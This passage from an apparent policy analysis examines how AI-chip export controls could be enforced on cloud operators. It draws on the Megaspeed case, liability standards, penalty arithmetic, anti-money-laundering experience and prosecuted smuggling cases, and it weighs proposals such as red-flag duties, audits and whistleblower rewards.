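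This evidence would have given more reason to ask about Chinese users, but it would not have justified an accusation of smuggling, because a customer that needs thousands of chips may reasonably help its provider pay for them. Any bank loans that Huang got because of Alibaba's business would not have shown the connection.

The business-substance test should have produced the earliest warning. A supplier considering a sale to Megaspeed in early 2024 could have asked for the previous year's figures, which showed $32.9 million in assets, almost no revenue and a loss too small for the company to have been employing many engineers. Given those figures, the supplier would have needed a convincing explanation of who was funding orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars and who wanted the chips.

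There could have been a convincing explanation, since new cloud companies usually buy equipment before earning much revenue and can rent a data centre instead of building one. Megaspeed reported almost $300 million in revenue for 2024, so it had at least some substantial business by then. It also received clean audit opinions, which give some assurance about the accounts but do not certify who controls a company or whether its customers resell their access.

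A reported inspection of Megaspeed's sites in late 2024 is more useful evidence than later visits by journalists. Tom's Hardware relays accounts of a nearly empty Singapore office and a Malaysian site without engineers, at a time when the business was expanding. AFP journalists found the Singapore office apparently empty in November 2026 and a two-desk office at the registered address in Bangkok. By then the company had lost access to new Nvidia chips and was under investigation, so an empty office is weak evidence of what it was like two years earlier.

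Usage records from the machines could have helped most in telling diversion from rental, because a chip that is drawing power and serving a customer in Malaysia has not gone to China. If Megaspeed had bought 10,000 chips but only 4,000 ever appeared in its usage records, investigators would have known to look for the other 6,000. Chips still in crates would also have been missing from those records, although a delivery record and a visit might have explained them.

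Megaspeed's accounts allow a very rough version of this calculation. Indosat reportedly paid about $43,500 for each chip in its servers. At that price, almost $3 billion would buy up to 69,000 chips. That is about four times the 17,000 chips that would account for Megaspeed's 2024 revenue if each were rented all year at $2 an hour. But some of the assets may not have been chips, the rental price may have been lower, and many chips may have arrived late in the year. The gap is therefore a reason to ask when the chips were installed, but it isn't evidence that three-quarters of them disappeared.

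Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, could also have helped. Bridge, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside more than 60 megawatts for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site. That is enough to run about 43,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and the rest of the server. Comparing the power actually used with the number of chips delivered might have shown that Megaspeed was using much less power than those chips would need. But power readings could not have identified Alibaba or any other remote user, and none for Megaspeed are public.

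Campbell reports in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks in a $2.8 Billion Data Center Loan* that JPMorgan and Citigroup lent money in 2025 to Bridge, a data centre operator that did business with Megaspeed. Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that another cloud company would take Megaspeed's place, but did not say why. A bank that checks only its borrower may learn little about the tenant whose rent will repay the loan.

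Megaspeed may soon provide some of the missing evidence. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A count that matches serial numbers against sales records from Nvidia and the server makers would be strong evidence of where the chips are now. The firm would also need customer contracts, payment records and old usage logs to find out who used the chips in 2024. Investigators would have more reason to trust the result if BIS could check a sample itself.

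## Liability, enforcement and the cost of stricter checks

A supplier could have asked Megaspeed who was lending it money, but asking would have risked a very large sale. Cloud operators face the same conflict with their own customers. A customer with something to hide may even offer to pay more than the market price, because few other operators will serve it. Whether an operator asks anyway depends on how the law treats operators that don't, how likely the government is to find out, and how much the operator would then lose.

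### Four standards of liability

Suppose Alder Analytics offers a Norwegian operator $2.50 per chip-hour for 5,000 H100s, when other customers pay $2. The first payment comes from a Shanghai company that Alder has never mentioned. The operator takes the money without asking about it, and engineers at a barred Chinese institute use the chips.

A knowledge standard can reward operators for not checking where payments come from, unless the warning signs are glaring. The government has to prove that the operator knew about the institute or was aware that its involvement was highly probable. Deliberately avoiding the facts also counts, but the government must prove that it was deliberate. An operator whose staff never check the source of payments can reply, perhaps truthfully, that nobody noticed. An operator that checks creates a record that prosecutors could later use against it.

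"Reason to know" normally means that a reasonable person with the same facts would have worked out the truth. The Shanghai payment and the high price might meet that test. But the export regulations treat the phrase as a synonym for "knowledge", so a rule-maker who wants the broader test would have to state it explicitly.

Under strict liability, an operator can be liable whatever it knew. BIS already applies this standard in civil cases, but it only helps where the operator needed a licence. Section 744.24 requires a licence only from someone with knowledge, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the 2023 rule on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies works the same way. If the Norwegian operator didn't know about the institute, it didn't need a licence and has violated nothing. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other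 countries doesn't depend on knowledge, so strict liability is more useful there.

A duty to resolve red flags would require the operator to investigate certain warning signs and keep the chips off until it had an explanation. The government would only have to show that one of these signs was present and that the operator went ahead without resolving it.

| Standard | What the government has to show | Operator that never asked | Operator that asked carefully and was deceived |
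|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The operator knew, or was aware of a high probability | Often escapes | Escapes |
| Reason to know, in the ordinary sense | A reasonable operator would have realised | Liable if the signs were clear | Usually escapes |
| Strict liability | The operator needed a licence and had none | Liable | Liable, though perhaps for less |
| Duty to resolve red flags | A warning sign appeared and the operator ignored it | Liable | Escapes if it kept records |

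For large orders, the duty to resolve red flags seems the best of the four, because only it reliably distinguishes careless operators from deceived ones. Strict liability gives operators a stronger reason to look for signs that no regulator has listed, but it may also lead them to turn away lawful customers they can't be sure about. Under the red-flag duty, operators would still need to ask a fixed set of questions for every large order, because a well-prepared customer may show none of the listed signs.

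### When a penalty deters

An operator that cares only about money will refuse a bad customer if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than the extra profit from accepting. In the example, Alder wants the chips for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. It would pay 50 cents more per chip-hour than the $2 the operator could get from another customer, so the operator would gain $5.4 million by accepting. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the fine must exceed $108 million to deter the operator.

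US law caps the civil penalty for an export violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Alder's total rent is $27 million, so if BIS treated the rent as the transaction's value, the fine could be at most $54 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 10 percent for the fine to deter. If BIS used the value of the chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum would be $300 million, and a chance of just under 2 percent would be enough. BIS could make its penalties much more effective by stating that it will use the chips' value, if the courts accept that reading.

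The House Select Committee on the CCP says exporters do poor due diligence because civil fines are tightly capped, and it wants Congress to raise the caps. That would help in some cases, but the cap already rises with the value of the deal, and a higher maximum does little if BIS rarely finds violations. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

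A larger fine also has no effect on an operator that can't pay it. If the Norwegian company has only $10 million to lose, the chance of detection would have to exceed 54 percent to deter it. Regulators could ask small operators for a deposit or insurance before those operators serve large customers, or threaten to cut off their supply of new chips.

Another remedy is to hold individuals responsible. For high-risk export licences, the committee wants chief executives to certify personally that their company has done reasonable due diligence and has controls against diversion. They would be liable for certifications they knew to be false or made recklessly. This would give chief executives a reason to pay for a proper compliance team. It would do less to stop sales staff from deceiving that team, as employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary did.

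### TD Bank and the record of ownership rules

Banks have faced much larger penalties than any cloud company. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated monitoring excluded 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

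TD's managers had kept its compliance budget roughly flat for years while its business grew. A penalty of this size should make other banks reconsider that policy, but it came after the policy had saved money for most of a decade. One of the regulators also capped the size of TD's American retail business, which may hurt a growing bank more than a fine. The equivalent for a cloud operator would be a limit on how many new chips it could install.

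FATF rates each country on its company ownership laws and, separately, on whether the authorities can find out who owns a company and stop criminals from misusing it. In April 2022, it reported that 52 percent of assessed countries had adequate laws, but only 9 percent were effective. It had given the United States its lowest rating for effectiveness in 2016. Britain got the second-highest in 2018, the same year Global Witness found the many odd filings in the British register, so a country with a good rating can still have serious gaps.

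### Six chip cases

Since the start of 2025, police and prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several cases over chips diverted to China. The table uses the House Select Committee's list, updated with the October guilty plea from *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). Apart from the guilty pleas, the details are allegations.

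| Case | Alleged cover | Reported size | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | A shell company, Luxuriate Your Life, as false end user | Not stated | Three people charged |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Front company in California | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Florida property company | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged |
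| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Chips relabelled with an invented brand and declared as "adapters" | At least $160 million | One guilty plea; two others charged |
| Supermicro-related, March 2026 | South-East Asian company as false end user | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; two others charged |
| Thai buyers, March 2026 | Thai companies as supposed purchasers | $170 million | Three people charged |

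All six cases concern hardware, which is unsurprising because renting compute was largely lawful until November 2026. Most involved a company that falsely claimed to be buying for itself, the same lie a cloud operator has to detect.

The largest case involves people connected with Supermicro. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, an employee in Taiwan and the broker Ting-Wei Sun arranged for a South-East Asian company to buy servers and send many of them to China in unmarked boxes. The buyer and the defendants allegedly gave Supermicro's compliance team false documents naming the buyer as the end user. When the team came to inspect the servers in August 2025, it allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas.

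Prosecutors say Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one box to another. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which ended its relationship with all three men.

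According to the indictment, as described by Fortune (2026), a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of chip-smuggling arrests in August 2025. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and kept working with the others. If this is true, he understood the risk and thought the business was worth it. We can't tell from this exchange how many other people the announcement deterred.

The sellers fared better in the case of the Thai buyers. The Department of Justice alleges that the conspiracy began in about May 2023, but Nvidia said the buyers failed its due diligence and got no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and one success doesn't show how many other buyers passed. Still, it suggests that a seller's checks can stop a front company.

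### Can BIS catch enough of them?

BIS has far fewer people than this work requires. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed overseas and a budget of $122 million, about a twenty-fifth of what TD Bank paid (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit enforces controls on all sensitive exports, not just chips. Kessler said it had more cases than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger".

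The administration requested $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the 2027 fiscal year, with 65 officials overseas. It requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million the year before, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. BIS may not receive the full amount. It requested $303 million for 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but received $68 million less.

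Penalties have still risen quickly. Kessler reported that BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and had already doubled its 2025 administrative penalties by July 2026. Recent settlements include $252 million from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Given the 2025 figures, he may be right. But an agency that justifies its staff by the fines they bring in has a reason to pursue large companies that can pay, even when a shell company with no money may have done more harm.

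Licensing staff matter too, because a red-flag duty works only if an uncertain operator can get an answer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's enforcement positions grew from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024, while positions in its licensing unit grew from 217 to 218. BIS had no long-term staffing plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers and technical experts to the licensing unit, compared with 370 new enforcement positions.

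### Does anti-money-laundering law cost more than it achieves?

A government should check whether the banks' system works before copying it. Ronald Pol (2020), a researcher in New Zealand, called it possibly the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover from criminals. Europol, the EU's police agency, gave a higher but still low estimate in 2016, that European authorities ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

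Under this system, FinCEN also received about 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports and more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2024 fiscal year. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks and wants lighter rules, found that the police or other agencies followed up on a median of about 4 percent of the suspicious-activity reports. Investigators can use a report without telling the bank, so the true share may be higher. The Internal Revenue Service has said that more than 80 percent of the criminal cases it recommends for prosecution involve someone who appears in a report under the same law, although some of those are routine cash reports that may have contributed little.

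Stricter checks also burden lawful customers. When a bank faces a heavy penalty for serving the wrong customer and earns little from each account, it may refuse a whole category of customers. The GAO estimated in 2018 that almost 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or not offered accounts to customers they considered high risk. Some of those customers were presumably laundering money, but many ran ordinary businesses that handle cash. A cloud operator could similarly decide to refuse any company with a Chinese founder.

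Estimates like Pol's leave out deterrence, which is a serious weakness. Suppose criminals would earn $6 trillion a year without AML rules but earn only $3 trillion with them, and the authorities recover $3 billion. The recovery rate of 0.1 percent looks like a failure, even though the rules have prevented $3 trillion of crime. The rate could be the same if the rules prevented nothing. Total criminal income is also largely guesswork, and banks would do some of the checking even without the rules to protect themselves from fraud.

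Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody can properly evaluate the anti-money-laundering system without better data. The lack of data is a problem for the system's defenders as well as its critics. Deterrence may be large, but governments can't assume it is, because the American property orders seem to have deterred hardly anyone. For compute, the share of chips that agents seize would be an equally poor measure. BIS should instead estimate whether barred laboratories have less computing power than they would without the rules, which is harder but closer to the rules' purpose.

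### Twenty fronts among ten thousand customers

Much of the waste in bank reporting comes from looking for something rare among a very large number of customers. Suppose a cloud operator has 10,000 customers, 20 of which are front companies, and uses a test that catches 90 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest customers. The test finds 18 of the 20 fronts but also flags 499 of the 9,980 honest customers, so only about one in 29 flagged customers is a front.

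Now suppose that the same 20 fronts are among 200 large customers, and the operator tests only those. It still finds 18, but it raises only nine false alarms because there are only 180 honest customers to test. Two out of three flagged customers are fronts, although the test is no better than before.

| Customers tested | Fronts found | Fronts missed | False alarms | Cost per front found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
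| 10,000 | 18 | 2 | 499 | About $574,000 |
| 200 | 18 | 2 | 9 | $30,000 |

The last column assumes that investigating a flagged customer costs $20,000. A lower cost would reduce both figures, but the first would still be 19 times the second. The difference also affects how seriously staff take each alarm, because someone who has cleared 28 honest companies in a row will probably not study the next one closely.

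This is the strongest argument for a compute threshold, but it works only if every front orders enough compute to exceed it. If ten of the fronts split their orders to stay below the threshold, the operator never tests them. It tests the other ten along with 190 honest companies, finds nine fronts and raises nine or ten false alarms. This is another reason to add up the orders of related customers when applying the threshold.

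An operator that wants to cover more customers could run a cheap test on everyone and a more expensive one on those who fail it. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it would cut the 517 flagged customers to 41, made up of 16 fronts and 25 honest companies. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since a front with convincing accounts probably has a convincing explanation too.

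A 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic, judging by the email experiments with company-formation agents, and no one has measured the rate for cloud operators.

### Burden, privacy and customers who leave

Cloud companies object first to the expense. Tan expects providers to do most of the vetting of users, partly because BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware, and expects this to raise their costs. Allison and Triolo add that the 2024 proposal would have required details that providers don't normally have, such as how a customer tests its model for safety and whether hackers have broken into its systems. Providers would have had to take the customer's word for much of this.

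The total cost depends mostly on how many customers the rule covers. A $20,000 check on each of 200 customers would cost $4 million, or about 0.15 percent of what those customers pay in a year if each rents just enough H100s to reach the § 744.24 threshold. The same check on 10,000 customers would cost $200 million, and for many of them it would exceed what the provider earns from the account. Allison and Triolo noted in 2024 that officials could defend the reporting rules as covering only a handful of foreign companies at first. Officials could not have defended the identity checks in the same way.

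A narrow rule would still be hard on small operators. Amazon can spread the salaries of a compliance team over thousands of customers, while a new GPU cloud may have only three customers. BIS could reduce this disadvantage by letting small operators share an approved checking service, as long as each remained responsible for its own customers.

Civil liberties groups have opposed financial reporting since long before cloud computing. The American Civil Liberties Union joined a bankers' association in challenging the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Supreme Court rejected their case in 1974. Such groups mainly object that the government collects information without a warrant about people it doesn't suspect of anything. Foreign customers have a further reason to worry because, as Tan points out, American intelligence law lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from US cloud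 providers. Tan adds that providers could technically monitor customers' work, though most say they don't.

Leaks are also a danger. In 2020, journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on a leak of more than 2,100 secret suspicious-activity reports. A leak of similar reports about compute use could reveal which company was training a new model, how large the model was and when it would be ready.

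A size threshold would address much of the privacy objection. Renting 100 H100s for a year costs about $1.75 million, so a rule that covers only rentals of at least that size would not affect a dissident with a website or a student with one server. The reports could also leave out the customer's code and data. The government should have to get a court order for any further information and delete reports it no longer needs. These limits would not protect trade secrets completely, because the size and timing of a training run are themselves valuable to a competitor.

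Allison and Triolo suggest an international agreement to reduce that risk. Each developer would report to its own government, governments would share selected information, and the cloud provider would only confirm that the developer had reported. This should be more acceptable to countries such as France, where a group of AI experts warned the president that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". But the arrangement is weak against shell companies, because Alder could report to whichever government asks the fewest questions about its owners. The provider should still check the owners itself.

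Some customers may leave American clouds. Moving to a Norwegian operator with the same hardware wouldn't help a barred customer, because § 744.24 covers those chips too. But honest customers who dislike disclosure could switch to Chinese chips, and Tan thinks compliance costs could push foreign data centres to do the same. This is a good reason to keep the checks quick and predictable for honest customers, but not to abandon the checks while Chinese chips remain scarce.

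### Ways to raise the chance of detection

Tan suggests compliance audits for any renter above a certain amount of compute. The replica servers in the Supermicro case show how an audit can fail if the inspector only counts boxes and reads stickers, which are easy to fake. A better audit would choose machines at random, switch them on, and compare the serial numbers stored in the chips with the manufacturer's records. For rented compute, the auditor could compare usage logs with invoices and bank receipts to check whether the company that paid for the chips is the one that used them.

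It also matters who pays the auditor. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the limit than auditors whom the plants chose and paid, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Ownership is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors paid by cloud operators would have the same reason to please their clients, and BIS could use the same remedy.

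The test orders suggested for resellers would also work on cloud operators. The results would show how often operators detect front companies, which nobody has measured, and operators would know that any suspicious order might come from the regulator. A single test reveals little about an operator, since even an operator that misses half of all fronts will pass half the time. Twenty tests across the market would give a rough idea of how common failures are. Because a test order harms nobody, a first failure should lead to a correction order and more tests instead of a large fine.

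**Whistleblower rewards.** Hiding the user of thousands of chips usually takes several people, any of whom could report it. In Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers allegedly got instructions to relabel chips through a group chat. FinCEN can pay people who report violations of AML or sanctions law between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties when these exceed $1 million. That programme doesn't directly cover the main export control law. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create a similar programme at BIS. An employee who reported the violation in the earlier example would receive at least $10.8 million of the $108 million fine, twice what the operator gained from renting to Alder.

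Rewards for tips look like the cheapest way to raise the chance of detection, because the people who report already know what happened. They work less well against a shell company that can't pay any penalty, so BIS would need a fund to pay rewards in those cases. It would also need staff to sort useful tips from worthless ones.

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it has taken specified steps. American banks already have one kind, so a customer named in a suspicious-activity report can't successfully sue the bank for filing it. In May 2026, BIS offered data centres a looser protection by allowing "bona fide" operators to continue lawful activities. Holland & Knight (2026) warns exporters and resellers against treating BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule as a blanket safe harbour.

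A more precise version could protect an operator that identified a large customer's owners, users and source of money, checked the answers against independent records, resolved any red flags and reported the order before switching on the chips. The operator would lose the protection if it knew the truth about the customer or ignored later signs. This would remove the main drawback of the knowledge standard, because an operator could use the questions it asked in its defence. Operators would also have less reason to refuse every customer who looks unusual.

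The danger is that operators will do only what is on the list, while customers learn to satisfy it. BIS could revise the list each year using the results of its test purchases. Operators would also need somewhere to take cases the list doesn't settle, and for now that means a licensing unit hardly larger than it was in 2013.
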